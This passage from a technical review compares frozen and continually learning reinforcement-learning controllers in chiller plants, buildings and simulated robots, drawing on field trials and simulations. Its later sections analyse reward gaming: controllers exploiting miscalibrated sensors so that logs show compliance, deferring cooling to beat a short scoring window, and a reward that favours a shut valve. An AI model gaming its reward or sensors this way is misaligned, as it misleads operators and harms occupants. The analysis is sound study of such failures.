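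The study's tasks are easier than controlling a real plant because the learners know when a task has changed and the limits are soft, meaning that the algorithm discourages violations without ruling them out. The study also did not test a frozen policy, so it cannot show whether learning caused more violations than freezing would have. In the running tasks, a frozen policy might have kept to the speed limit better, because a robot that has lost a leg and not adapted is probably slow.

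### A frozen policy over an adaptive inner loop

Another design keeps the learned policy frozen and lets only a small controller beneath it adapt. Vernade and colleagues tested this on Half-Cheetah without a speed limit. They trained a running policy for a million steps, froze it and ran it for another million. After 200,000 steps with the frozen policy, they halved the friction in all six joints, as lubrication might. The policy's performance dropped sharply because its torques no longer suited the joints, although the same gait would still have worked.

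In the layered version, the policy chooses target angles for the joints, and a low-level controller computes

torque = k₁ · target angle + k₂ · actual angle + k₃ · joint speed

With fixed gains of 1, −1 and 0, this version matched the original policy before the change and did only slightly better than it afterwards. Vernade and colleagues then used a form of model-reference adaptive control to adjust k₃ so that the joints would move as they had before the change. They fitted the reference model to 200,000 steps of normal running. This largely restored the old joint behaviour, and the frozen policy could control the robot again.

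The update to k₃ depends only on errors in predicting the joints' motion, not on how far the robot runs. In a chiller plant, a frozen policy could similarly choose setpoints while adaptive loops kept worn valves and fans on target. Energy savings would then not affect any parameters, so learning could not cause the slow climb from 45 to 47°F. A loop that relied on the faulty sensor would still make the water two degrees too warm, but it would not adjust itself to save more energy.

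An inner loop can correct only for changes that affect the variable it controls. If a cooling tower fouls, its fans may still hit their target speed exactly even though the balance between fan power and chiller power that minimizes their total has shifted, and the frozen policy would keep choosing the old balance.

Vernade and colleagues also designed the adaptation around the change they were about to make. They knew only friction would change, so they adjusted only the gain that compensates for it, in very small steps and within fixed limits. They also had to change the update rule, because the robot's contact with the ground makes its motion highly nonlinear and the usual stability guarantees no longer applied. They describe continued training of the policy as an alternative but did not compare it with their method.

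### Losing the ability to learn

A learner that keeps training can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things, which is different from forgetting old ones. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) describes a network trained to tell pairs of image types apart, one pair after another. It got up to 88% right on early pairs, but by the 2,000th it did little better than a network with no hidden layers, and sometimes worse.

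Dohare and colleagues found the same problem in a simulated ant robot when they changed the friction under its feet every 2 million steps. Standard PPO did well until the first change and then kept getting worse. More surprisingly, it also failed when the friction never changed. Average performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. Most of the network's units had become dormant, contributing almost nothing to its output.

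Loss of plasticity probably depends more on the number of weight updates than on the number of control steps. A controller that acts every five minutes needs about 28 years to take 3 million steps, but one that makes 10,000 updates a night reaches 3 million updates in ten months. Steps and updates are not strictly comparable, but this suggests that the problem could arise within a plant's lifetime. Rusting Pendulum could not have revealed it, because its learner adjusts only the weights on fixed features and has no hidden units that could go dormant.

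Dohare and colleagues propose a remedy called continual backpropagation. It scores each unit by the size of its output multiplied by the size of its outgoing weights, averaged over recent steps, and occasionally replaces the lowest-scoring unit with a new random one. The new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so at first it has no effect on the output. In one image experiment, the method replaced one unit in a layer of 512 about every 200 updates. Combined with a little weight decay, it kept the ant improving at constant friction for all 50 million steps. Weight decay alone also helped, but it kept the weights too small for the ant to settle into a good way of walking. Leakage has a similar drawback in adaptive control.

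Plasticity loss may be milder in plants that wear slowly. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) found that networks lost much less plasticity when each task blended into the next than when tasks switched abruptly. They argue that a small change moves the best parameters only slightly, so training can follow them, whereas a sudden change can leave the network stuck in a poor solution. Their experiments used images and text, and their explanation does not account for the ant's failure at constant friction, where only the learner's behaviour and the resulting data changed.

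Preserving plasticity may also be the wrong priority. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) tested continual backpropagation on simulated robots in continually changing environments. The method generally did no better than TD3, the standard algorithm it was built on, which suggests that retaining what the learner already knew was the harder problem there.

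The usual protections against forgetting have drawbacks in an ageing plant. EWC holds weights near values that suited the plant when it was newer. Retraining on all past data, as Luo and colleagues' chiller controller did, retains last summer's data, but also readings taken before equipment wore and readings from sensors that may have been wrong.

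## Field trials in cooling plants, buildings and industry

A real plant ages only once, so a frozen policy and a learning one can't be tested on it under the same wear, as they can in simulation. Its owner also may not want to run experimental software for long. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) found four earlier peer-reviewed trials of reinforcement learning in homes, with 43 test days in total. There have been more trials in commercial buildings, including two in which DeepMind, Google and Trane ran a controller that retrained every day.

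### Two chiller plants with daily retraining

Luo and colleagues tested their controller on two cooling plants, one serving several buildings on a university campus and the other a complex of shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Each trial lasted about three months, in a season when the weather was changing between warm and cool. As described earlier, the controller used ten neural networks, searched up to about 100,000 actions every five minutes, and explored with a 5% probability at each step.

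Each network made 25 predictions for every candidate action. One was the plant's average power use over the next 15 minutes, and the others were the highest or lowest values that the 24 constrained readings would reach in that time. The software trained the networks by comparing their predictions for past actions with what happened in the plant in the 15 minutes after each one.

Luo and colleagues describe the daily cycle as "policy iteration directly on the real system". Policy iteration alternates between estimating how well the current policy performs and changing the policy to favour the actions that the estimates rate highest. Here, retraining revised the estimates with the latest day's data, and the search then chose different actions because the estimates had changed. Those actions produced the next day's data. (A textbook version would evaluate only the current policy, while these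 networks also learned from its predecessors' data. That probably matters little over 15 minutes, which leaves room for only two further actions.)

Over three months of alternate days, the plant ran under about 45 successive versions of the policy, so the trials tested periodic retraining rather than a frozen policy. Later writers have nevertheless described the system as if it did not learn during deployment. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) calls the agent "trained offline", although he also notes the daily retraining, and Ali and colleagues list it as frozen.

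Luo and colleagues used learning only for the faster settings. The plant's operators did not want chillers switching on and off more than once every two hours, and a network with a 15-minute horizon could not account for that limit. The team therefore wrote a fixed rule, based on engineering knowledge and old data, to choose how many chillers to run. They left the order in which the chillers took turns to the existing system, because it could change only every few weeks.

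### How the trials measured savings

The learned controller and Trane's conventional program ran the plant on alternate days. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran on every day of the week once a fortnight. Luo and colleagues discarded the two hours after each handover so that one controller's effects would not affect the other's results. They then sorted the remaining hours into bands by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the two controllers within each band, and averaged the differences, weighting each band by the time the plant spent in it.

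Two hours may be too short for a building that stores heat in its concrete. If the learned controller let the building warm slightly by the end of its day, the conventional program would start the next day with extra heat to remove, and the comparison would overstate the learned controller's performance. The limits on water temperature would have kept this effect small.

The learned controller used about 9% less energy than the conventional program at the university and 13% less at the commercial complex, and it kept sensor readings within their limits about as often. Engineers had tuned the conventional program while preparing the sites, so the savings over an ordinary, untuned plant would probably have been larger.

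Savings were greatest in cool weather and at low load. On a hot, busy day most of the machines have to run near capacity, so a controller has few options to choose from. At other times the learned controller could trade chiller power against cooling-tower power. The conventional program kept the condenser water's target temperature constant, while the learned controller usually chose colder water, and the plant's total power use was lower when it did. The learned controller also learned to compensate for a miscalibrated temperature sensor.

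The 9% and 13% savings are averages over successive policies. Some of the roughly 45 versions may have saved much more than others, and the early ones were trained on far less data than the late ones.

### Why the savings rose

In one of the trials, savings increased over time. Luo and colleagues plotted the average savings since the start, which understates how fast savings were growing. For example, if the average were 5% halfway through and 9% at the end, savings in the second half alone would have averaged 13%.

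Learning is a plausible cause. About 45 days in control would have given the controller some 13,000 five-minute samples of its own decisions, about 650 of them from deliberate exploration. Those samples contained information that the old logs lacked. Early versions of the networks had predicted energy use from the plant's state alone, regardless of the settings. Even after Luo and colleagues redesigned the inputs, the networks could not learn how the number of condenser pumps affected energy use, which is one reason later versions were trained only on the learned controller's data.

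But Luo and colleagues offer two other explanations: software fixes during the trial, and autumn weather that left more room for savings. Sorting the hours into weather bands ensures that the two controllers face comparable conditions, but it does not rule out the weather explanation, because the mix of conditions still changes as the season advances. Suppose a frozen controller saved 5% in hot hours and 15% in cool ones. Its cumulative savings would be 5% after a hot first month and 10% once half of all hours had been cool, without any learning.

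The engineers were also changing the system. They relaxed constraints after noticing that the conventional program took useful actions the learned controller was not allowed to take, and looser constraints can raise savings by themselves. During the live experiment, they also made several improvements to the software that turned the controller's choices into equipment commands.

Luo and colleagues ran no ablations, which could have separated these causes by removing one component and measuring the difference. Weather, load, equipment and sensors all changed during the trials, so a reliable comparison would have required running each version for a long time, and three months was not enough. Plotting savings over time within a single weather band would be an easier, partial check. A rising trend within one band would be evidence against the weather explanation, but the software fixes could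 still account for it. Luo and colleagues published savings by band for a whole trial and savings over time for all bands together, but not savings over time within each band.

The trials are good evidence that a retrained controller that engineers look after can beat a well-tuned conventional one. It is unknown how much of the rise came from retraining.

### Google's data centres and a disputed label

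The chiller trials grew out of earlier work on Google's own data centres, which Gamble and Gao described in a 2018 DeepMind post. Luo and colleagues say their core algorithm is similar to the one used there. A data centre needs a fairly steady amount of cooling, while the demand from classrooms and restaurants changes as they fill and empty during the day. The newer system also had to coordinate several chillers and decide how many pumps to run, which brought many more constraints.

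Whether Google's data-centre controller used reinforcement learning is disputed. Rawat counts the two trials with Trane as reinforcement learning, but will not count Google's data centres without a public primary source showing that their controller was not simply using predictive control. The title of a 2018 paper by Lazic and co-authors at Google, *Data Center Cooling Using Model-Predictive Control*, gives some reason for this caution, although the paper may describe a different system.

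Rawat's distinction looks hard to maintain if the two algorithms are similar. A predictive controller uses a model to forecast the results of possible actions and picks the action with the best forecast. Luo and colleagues' controller does the same most of the time. Its networks also learn from the results of its own actions, but an adaptive predictive controller can do that too. Mulayim and colleagues call the boundary between predictive control and model-based reinforcement learning "blurry" for this reason.

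The update schedule of a control policy matters more than what it is called when choosing between freezing it and letting it learn. Neither Luo and colleagues nor Rawat gives this schedule for Google's data centres.

### Two months in an occupied house

Mulayim and colleagues compared a fixed model with one that kept learning. They ran the trial in an occupied house in West Lafayette, Indiana, with a heat pump and backup electric heating. A model predictive controller ran the heating for one month and a reinforcement learner called Ibex-RL ran it for another. Both set the thermostat every hour, planned 24 hours ahead, and aimed for 18°C between midnight and 6 a.m. and 20°C at other times.

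They also used the same simple model of the house, in which heat leaks from the indoor air to the outdoors and flows between the air and the building's mass. The engineers fitted the predictive controller's model to old data once and did not update it. Ibex-RL began by imitating the existing controller's behaviour in the old data. After its first day of operation, it adjusted its model every night to reduce errors in its temperature predictions.

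| | Predictive control | Ibex-RL |
|---|---|---|
| House model | Fixed | Updated nightly after the first day |
| Balance of comfort and energy | Price of discomfort reset every 12 hours | Planning weights updated nightly after the first day |
| Energy saved against a constant setpoint | 18.1% (95% interval 4.4 to 30.9%) | 20.9% (95% interval 2.6 to 38.3%) |
| Comfort | Acceptable | Three reports of discomfort |

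The learner saved 2.8 percentage points more energy, but the standard error of that difference is about 11 points if the estimates are roughly independent, so the results do not show which of the two saves more energy.

Comfort differed more clearly. Ibex-RL kept the house cooler, especially while it was first adapting. One complaint came soon after the start and two midway through the month. When it is 0°C outside, lowering a room from 20°C to 19°C cuts heat loss by 5%, so part of Ibex-RL's saving may have come from the lower temperature rather than from better control.

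This result was odd because the controller's stated objective penalized discomfort heavily. Mulayim and colleagues set the penalty at $3 per degree of error per hour, equal to the price of 20 kilowatt-hours of electricity at the local rate of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. But Ibex-RL planned with a simpler internal cost function, whose weights came from imitating the old controller. The $3 penalty affected only the nightly updates, which adjusted those weights to raise the predicted reward of the next day's plan.

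Over the month, those updates steadily increased the weight on temperature errors, which pushed the controller towards comfort. A copy frozen on the first day would have kept its inherited weights. This is some of the best field evidence for learning after deployment. It also supports setting the weights properly beforehand, since the occupants had to put up with the controller while it adjusted. The midway complaints suggest that two weeks of updates had not been enough.

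Unlike the simple reward-following rule, the updates used the reward that the model predicted for planned temperatures and power use, not the reward just received from the house. An unexpectedly low energy bill would therefore not directly reinforce whatever the controller had done that day. A faulty thermometer could still cause control errors, because the nightly model update trained on its readings.

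The predictive controller also adapted, so the trial did not isolate the effect of freezing. Every 12 hours, it calculated the lowest weight on discomfort that it predicted would leave fewer than 10% of people dissatisfied, then multiplied that weight by 1.1 for the day or 0.2 for the night. The two controllers therefore differed both in how they balanced comfort against energy and in whether their models changed.

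Reinforcement learning did save work. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that another house would need nine days of work with predictive control and six with reinforcement learning. Both totals include four days of installation and commissioning. The rest is control engineering, which would take five days for predictive control and two for reinforcement learning.

Mulayim and colleagues originally planned to use Gnu-RL, a 2019 system that also imitates an existing controller before adapting online. According to Luo and colleagues, its developers had used it to control a single room in an office building. Gnu-RL fits a general linear model to the data. The model's parameters have no direct physical meaning, and engineers have to set the system's cost weights by hand. Mulayim and colleagues found it unworkable in the house and built on a modified version with a physical model and learned weights.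 An algorithm that keeps learning still depends on the model its designers gave it, and nightly updates would not have turned Gnu-RL's general model into a physical one.

### Policies trained before deployment

Most of the earlier trials in homes put the learning before the deployment. Three of the four that Mulayim and colleagues list trained their policies in simulators:

- In Knoxville, Tennessee, a policy controlled two-zone air conditioning for five days and cut costs by 11–21% against a simulated baseline.
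- In Dübendorf, Switzerland, a policy controlled radiant heating for five days and saved 27% of energy.
- A later policy in the same Swiss building controlled ceiling heating panels for 30 days and saved 26–32%, with no loss of comfort.

In the fourth trial, by contrast, the controller had no prior training. It learned from 15 days of interaction with a test room in Leuven, Belgium, before a three-day test in which it shifted cooling towards hours of high solar output.

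Both Swiss policies saved a larger share of energy than Ibex-RL did, but this is weak evidence about the effect of freezing a policy because the baselines, climates and heating systems all differ. A policy that does well for five days has also had little time to become outdated.

There are similar examples in larger buildings. Ali and colleagues list a 2018 system by Zhang and Lam as frozen after training in a calibrated simulator, and Luo and colleagues cite its use on one floor of an office building. The data-centre policy by Zhan and co-authors, described earlier, is another example. It was trained on operating logs and then ran for 14 days.

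The practice continues in newer work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) reports training several agents in a simulated copy of a house and installing the best one in the real, occupied building without first fine-tuning it there. Ali and colleagues switched their hotel system from a frozen policy to nightly learning, partly because the frozen policy could not adapt, but neither version has yet controlled real equipment.

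Some trained policies transfer poorly. *Designing reinforcement learning algorithms for building HVAC control* describes a controller in a building test facility that kept the rooms comfortable in some cases and failed in others. The researchers' follow-up simulations suggested that its algorithm coped poorly with many possible actions. If so, more training data alone might not have fixed it. A frozen policy can therefore fail in the field because its algorithm was poorly chosen, and continued learning with the same algorithm would have the same weakness.

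The most striking frozen controllers are outside buildings, in the stratospheric balloons and fusion reactors that Behdin and colleagues mention. A plasma discharge in a research tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion machine, lasts seconds. The equipment wears little in that time, and engineers can inspect the results and retrain the controller before the next discharge. A chiller plant runs without such pauses, but it wears slowly enough that engineers have time to install a new version of the controller.

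### Why no trial isolates freezing

The best-documented trials cover several update schedules, but each also differs from the others in its plant, algorithm and baseline.

| System | When it learned | Time in use | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, university | Retrained daily | About three months, on alternate days | 9% less energy than a tuned conventional program |
| Luo and colleagues, commercial complex | Retrained daily | About three months, on alternate days | 13% less energy than a tuned conventional program |
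| Ibex-RL, Indiana house | Beforehand, then nightly after the first day | One month | 20.9% less energy than a constant setpoint; three complaints |
| Predictive control, Indiana house | Fixed model; discomfort price reset every 12 hours | One month | 18.1% less energy than a constant setpoint |
| Leuven test room | 15 days of interaction | Three test days | More cooling at times of high solar output |
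| Knoxville house | Beforehand, in a simulator | Five days | 11–21% lower cost than a simulated baseline |
| Dübendorf, radiant heating | Beforehand, in a simulator | Five days | 27% less energy than a measured baseline |
| Dübendorf, ceiling panels | Beforehand, in a simulator | 30 days | 26–32% less energy than a measured baseline |

To isolate the effect of freezing a controller, engineers would have to run two copies of it in the same plant, with updates turned off in one. Suppose daily energy use still varies by 5% (one standard deviation) after correction for the weather, and continued learning saves an extra 2% of energy. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, the engineers would need about 98 days with each copy, or more than six months in total if they alternated between the two, even if each day's result were independent of the last.

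The date of the freeze also affects the comparison. A copy frozen in its first week has seen little data, so a learner that overtakes it may only be finishing its training. A copy frozen after a year would give a better measure of how much a fixed policy's performance falls as the plant ages. Luo and colleagues say that fouling reduces a chiller's capacity and performance over months to years. Three months of operation can show the benefit of extra data, but may be too short to show much of the harm from wear. The trials in the table are therefore poor evidence on whether frozen policies degrade.

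A learner's logs can be used to estimate how a frozen copy would have performed without running it, but the estimate's accuracy can depend on which policies produced the logs. Rawat tested this kind of estimate in a simulated market where a firm chooses discounts, ranking six pricing policies from logged data alone and comparing the ranking with their true values. A standard method's rankings had a correlation of −0.04 with the true values when the logs came from a policy that set discounts at random, and 0.70 when they came from a mixture of seven past policies.

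The random discounts covered every action, but they kept the market in a narrow range of conditions that rarely occurred under the best policy. This may be less of a problem in a chiller plant, because the weather and the building's occupants determine much of its state. The logs of a controller that retrains daily also contain data from many past policies. Still, a frozen copy that let the condenser water run warmer for weeks could take the plant into conditions that those logs barely cover.

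The chiller trials measured success by the metered energy that the controller was optimising and by whether sensor readings stayed within the limits it had to obey. If a continually learning controller exploited a faulty sensor and its frozen copy did not, the exploit would count as an energy saving. A trial comparing the two would need separate, recently calibrated instruments that neither could use for control or training.

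## Evidence from plants on sensors and measured proxies

Neither Luo and colleagues nor Mulayim and colleagues report a learner harming a live plant by exploiting a sensor or a reward, and no such case seems to have been published. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that this doesn't happen, because few learning controllers have run in real buildings for more than a few months, and researchers would probably have reported an exploit as an energy saving. The closest thing to a documented case is an ambiguous one from the chiller-plant trials.

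### Two thermometers and one limit

Each chiller had a thermometer where the chilled water left it, and a master sensor measured the water in the supply pipe. A chiller used its own thermometer to hold its setpoint, but the 45°F limit applied to the master sensor's reading. At some point a chiller's thermometer read 2°F higher than the master sensor, so when that chiller was set to 45°F, the master sensor read 43°F. The controller learned to save energy by setting the chiller to 47°F, which raised the master reading to the 45°F limit.

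Luo and colleagues list this among the improvements their controller discovered, as a correction for a miscalibrated sensor. Whether it was a correction depends on which sensor was wrong:

| Error | True water temperature at a 45°F setpoint | True water temperature at a 47°F setpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Chiller thermometer reads 2°F high | 43°F | 45°F |
| Chiller reads 1°F high, master reads 1°F low | 44°F | 46°F |
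| Master sensor reads 2°F low | 45°F | 47°F |

If the chiller's thermometer was wrong, the controller avoided two degrees of needless cooling. If the master was wrong, the controller broke the limit while the log showed compliance, as in the earlier example of the faulty pipe sensor. The master reads 43°F and then 45°F in every row. The controller checks the limit against that reading alone, so further training on the same two readings could not make it behave differently in the two cases.

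Some evidence favours the harmless explanation. Luo and colleagues plotted each chiller's thermometer against the master sensor for hours when only that chiller was running, because the two should then agree. In one plot the points jump at the time the chiller thermometers were calibrated, which suggests that at least part of the error was in those thermometers, though the plot may show a different episode. Luo and colleagues also point out that two perfect sensors can disagree because they sit at different places in the pipework. That probably doesn't explain this gap, because water usually warms along a pipe, which would make the master sensor read higher than the chiller thermometer, and it read lower.

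Readings from the other chillers might have shown where the fault was. If all three thermometers read 2°F above the master, one bad master sensor would be a simpler explanation than three equally bad thermometers. If only one did, the fault would more likely be at that chiller. An engineer could make this comparison from the logs, but the controller's limits on readings did not require it, because each limit applied to a single named sensor.

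Luo and colleagues cite readings that stayed within their limits as evidence that the occupants stayed comfortable, but the readings would also have stayed within those limits with water at 47°F.

### What happens after the repair

Suppose a technician recalibrates the faulty sensor while the controller is still setting 47°F. If the chiller's thermometer was wrong, the chiller starts making water that really is at 47°F. If the master sensor was wrong, the water was already at 47°F and the master now reads it correctly. The log shows a sudden two-degree violation in both cases, but the water has become warmer only in the first.

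As in the earlier example, a policy frozen at 47°F would not respond to the repair, so it would break the limit until the fallback controller took over. A controller that retrains daily would have new data by the next morning, but old data can slow its adjustment. If a network trained on 30 days with the old offset and one day without it, and could not distinguish the two periods, its best estimate of the offset would still be about 1.9°F. With 30 days of each, the estimate would be 1°F.

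The network can avoid this delay if it receives both thermometer readings as inputs. Even a frozen network can then calculate the current gap between them and adjust for it, if its training data included different gaps. For this fault, the choice of inputs may matter more than whether the policy keeps learning.

Luo and colleagues found other sensor problems when they examined the data from their first site. Some sensors were stuck on one value, some gave physically impossible readings, and some used different units from the limits. A units mismatch can disable a limit. For example, if a sensor reports in Celsius, its readings for chilled water will never come near a limit of 45 set in Fahrenheit. The team corrected some of the faulty readings by inferring the right values from other variables, and dropped the rest from the training data. Similar faults appeared during live control, and the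 team found some of them only by watching the controller closely or after the plant had automatically switched it off.

### Where a sensor sits

Prakash, Touzani and colleagues (2020) warn in the abstract of *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Buildings* that assumptions about sensor placement can fail when a controller moves from simulation to a real building, but their three worked cases concern other assumptions. They trained controllers in simulation and ran them in a single-zone test building with solar panels and a battery at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Every 15 minutes, a controller chose the temperature and flow of the supply air and the battery's charge or discharge rate.

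Prakash and colleagues trained two controllers that differed only in the random seed, which determines a network's starting weights. In shadow mode, the two controllers chose air temperatures that differed by 4.3°C on average. They also trained one controller with calibrated data on the supply fan's power and another with uncalibrated data. The air temperatures these two chose differed by 3.9°C, even though the fan typically accounted for only about 8.5% of the building's load. Prakash and colleagues conclude that the fan data had the largest effect on all three settings, but their figures show that the seed had a larger effect on air temperature. Some of the difference attributed to the fan data may therefore come from randomness in training.

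In the third case, the simulated battery always charged and discharged at the requested rate, but the real one often didn't. Energy cost more than twice as much over 24 hours with the real battery as with the simulated one. A controller that kept learning might have reduced the extra cost by discovering what the battery could do, but not eliminated it, since a battery that falls short of its commands is less useful with any controller.

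The controllers in these three cases gained nothing from the errors, so none of the cases is exploitation. The same is true of the simulator-trained policy in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*. In the occupied house, indoor temperatures often approached or exceeded the upper comfort limit, partly because the simulator did not reproduce the sun's heat accurately. A frozen policy will repeat an error like this every sunny day, but engineers can predict it and correct for it.

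A learning policy can exploit a sensor's placement when that one sensor represents a space where conditions vary. If a thermostat hangs close to an air vent, cold air reaches it before reaching the desks on the far side of the room, so a short burst of cooling can bring the reading to its target while the desks stay warm. A policy rewarded for low energy use and a good thermostat reading would learn to favour short bursts. This is plausible, but the trials contain no documented example.

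Engineers often measure buildings in ways that could hide a problem in a single room. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a field system that calculated the heat entering each room from the whole unit's power and the size of the room's inlet pipe. If a pipe became blocked, the calculation could still show the room receiving its usual heat. *The Smart Buildings Control Suite* (2024), a benchmark for building controllers, does not give the controller data on individual rooms. It reports that readings from dozens of temperature sensors were too noisy to be useful as inputs, and it measures comfort as the average deviation from the setpoint across all zones.

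An average temperature deviation can hide one room that is much too warm. In a building with ten zones, one room that is 5°C too warm gives an average deviation of 0.5°C, the same as if every room were half a degree off. If that room also takes the most energy to cool, perhaps because it faces west, leaving it warm saves the most energy for a given average deviation. A frozen policy would leave the same room too warm every summer, and its occupants would eventually get somebody to fix the problem. A continually learning policy could start undercooling a different room after a tenant rearranged the partitions or a technician moved a sensor.

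A frozen policy with a memory can infer some of what its sensors don't measure. *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains such a policy across varied buildings and operating conditions, so that it has to estimate a building's hidden thermal state from recent history. The policy adjusts only the thermostat setpoint, which the software clips to a comfortable range. Clipping protects the occupants only to the extent that the thermostat's reading matches the temperature where they sit.

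### Putting off energy use

A controller scored over a short period can gain by leaving heat in the building for later. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues give a simple equation for the temperature T of a zone:

C · dT/dt = (outdoor temperature − T)/R + heat from equipment, people and sun − cooling

C is the heat needed to warm the zone by 1°C, and R measures the insulation between the zone and the outdoors. Cooling counts as a negative heat input. Suppose a large office has a C of 500 kWh per °C and needs 1,000 kW of cooling to hold its temperature steady. If the controller supplies only 800 kW for 15 minutes, the building gains 50 kWh of heat and warms by 0.1°C.

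If the chillers remove six units of heat per unit of electricity, the controller has saved 8.3 kWh. But the plant still has to remove most of that heat later. If it does so in the hot afternoon, when the chillers remove only five units per unit of electricity, this takes up to 10 kWh. The controller has then wasted energy overall, but its 15-minute score counts only the saving. The temperature reading may also barely change in those 15 minutes. A thermometer with a 15-minute time constant would show only about 37% of the warming by then.

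Electricity tariffs can make deferral much more expensive. In the tariff that Prakash and colleagues assumed, a kilowatt-hour cost $0.13 until 4 p.m. and $1.33 from then until 9 p.m. A controller that looked only 15 minutes ahead would have been rewarded at 3:45 for saving 13 cents, even if it then had to spend more than ten times as much. (Their controllers were trained on cumulative reward, so they had a reason to do the opposite and cool the building early.)

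Luo and colleagues report no deferral of cooling, despite their 15-minute horizon. The limit on supply-water temperature and the fixed rule for the number of chillers would both have restricted it. In the office example, a controller allowed to let the building warm by 2°C would reach that limit in five hours and could then defer no more cooling.

Further learning would not cure deferral, because the score used to train the learner leaves out the later electricity use. A frozen policy and a continual learner with the same 15-minute score would therefore make the same mistake. The learner might also defer more if a faulty sensor made the temperature allowance look larger. Scoring over a longer period would help, but it would also make it harder to tell which action caused which saving. Another remedy is to penalize the controller for heat left in the building at the end of each period. At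 five units of heat per unit of electricity, the office controller's penalty would be 10 kWh, which is more than the 8.3 kWh it saved.

### The closed valve

The clearest known reward fault in a building controller is the energy bonus that Ali and colleagues set to zero in the hotel, because a shut valve would have earned it. Leaving out the small penalties for moving and opening the valve, the reward at each step is

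0.4 × comfort + 0.6 × energy

The comfort term is 0 when the room is within 0.5°C of its target temperature and falls to −1 when it is 2°C or more away. The energy term is −α(E − T) when consumption E is above the target T, and β(T − E) when it is below. The bonus β is now zero.

Even without the bonus, shutting the valve can score better than keeping the room comfortable. A shut valve earns −0.4 per step once the room is more than 2°C too warm, while a comfortable room earns −0.6α(E − T), where E is energy consumption and T is its target. With the published α of 1.5, the shut valve scores better whenever consumption exceeds the target by more than 0.44 in the reward's energy units. For air-handling units, where α is 2.5, the threshold is 0.27. Whether a real unit reaches these levels depends on how the software scales energy, but the target is strict. Ali and colleagues set it at the fifth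 percentile of past consumption during active operation, so a unit that ran as before would exceed it about 95% of the time.

The capped comfort penalty caused problems in the simulations, where one version of the controller spent between 11% and 51% of its steps more than 2°C from the target. The penalty is flat in that range, so small improvements did not reduce it and the controller had no signal to guide it back towards the target. A penalty that kept rising with distance from the target would have provided that signal.

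The safety envelope would not keep the valve open, because at ten percentage points per step a fully open valve could shut in 50 minutes or a little more. The software also removes the controller from service if it measures comfort violations 60% of the time. That check would catch a valve that stayed shut all day, but perhaps not one that was shut every afternoon.

A frozen policy trained on the faulty reward would keep the valve shut from its first day, and engineers would probably notice during shadow mode. A continual learner could behave sensibly in shadow mode and learn to keep the valve shut months later, for example when a hot spell pushed consumption far enough above the target. The nightly learner is penalised for deviating from the policy in service, which makes this less likely, but small changes could still add up because each newly promoted policy becomes the reference for the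 next.

Their simulator also got the effect of valve positions wrong for some units. It predicted this effect by looking up similar moments in the hotel's records, where valves tended to be open when rooms were hot, and for those units it reproduced that correlation instead of the cooling that an open valve causes. On 26 of 45 units, simulated energy use fell when the valve opened and rose when it closed. A policy trained on those units could have learned that opening a valve saves energy, and freezing the policy would have preserved the mistake. Ali and colleagues found the fault by comparing the simulator with the raw data, and later stopped using a simulator for training.

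The energy meter also needed repair during the shadow trial, so the software recorded energy as missing. If it had recorded zero instead, every action would have appeared to use no energy.

### Small violations that pay

Manjavacas, Campoy-Nieves and colleagues (2024), in *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control*, found a milder version of the same trade-off in a simulated data centre. The controllers could choose any heating and cooling setpoints within wide ranges, and the recommended air temperature was 18–27°C. The reward penalised power use and each degree outside the recommended range, with equal weights. The TD3 algorithm earned a higher average reward than the rule-based controller in all three climates tested. It used much less power but let the temperature leave the recommended range more often. Manjavacas and colleagues describe these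 violations as "ultimately profitable for the agent".

Such violations increase the reward because avoiding them requires a safety margin. A controller that holds the room a degree below the limit needs extra cooling all the time, while one that runs close to the limit is penalized only when it overshoots. The violations were small, less than 0.7°C above the limit in the hot climate. This may well be acceptable for server equipment. If so, the mistake is calling 27°C a limit when the reward lets the controller exceed it to save cooling.

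In a simulated office, another algorithm let rooms get as much as 2.4°C too cold, mainly because it adapted poorly when the comfort range changed for the summer. Manjavacas and colleagues reduced comfort violations in most cases by giving comfort more weight, but beyond a certain point more weight made no difference because the controller had reached its performance limit.

The frozen policies in these tests repeated their small violations through each simulated year. The same reward would not train a continual learner to stop, and the learner would adjust the size of the violations as conditions changed. If fouling increased the energy needed for each degree of cooling, the same penalty would justify less cooling, and the learner would exceed the limit by more. An engineer who tested the controller with clean equipment would have seen only the smaller violations.

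### Lower bills with broken sensors

Simulations can also show what a sensor fault does to a controller that never learns from it. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning*, trained a standard controller and then replaced some of its temperature readings with random values between 10 and 40°C. They simulated a four-zone building in August in Riverside, California, with a comfort range of 20–24.4°C. These are the results for the worst zone, with and without their protective system:

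| Chance that a reading is faulty | Standard: violations | Standard: energy cost | Protected: violations | Protected: energy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% | 258 | 0.4% | 258 |
| 20% | 15.6% | 228 | 0.7% | 265 |
| 40% | 34.9% | 206 | 2.5% | 298 |
| 80% | 50.4% | 185 | 8.9% | 317 |

With 80% of its readings faulty, the standard controller cost 28% less to run than with working sensors, but one zone was outside the comfort range half the time. This behavior is not exploitation, because nothing in the experiment rewarded the controller for the fault. But if a learner kept training on energy cost and the faulty readings, the lower bills could easily register as success.

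*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests what happens when a learner trains on a faulty sensor. In one simulation, a robot received a large false bonus whenever it moved fast enough and hit something hard enough, a fault modelled on sensor failures in real legged robots. A standard learner did worse at its real task than one that never received the bonus. This is unsurprising because each false bonus was worth at least 4,000 points. Faults in a plant would usually add far less reward. The robot could also trigger the fault itself, whereas a plant sensor usually drifts regardless of what the controller does.

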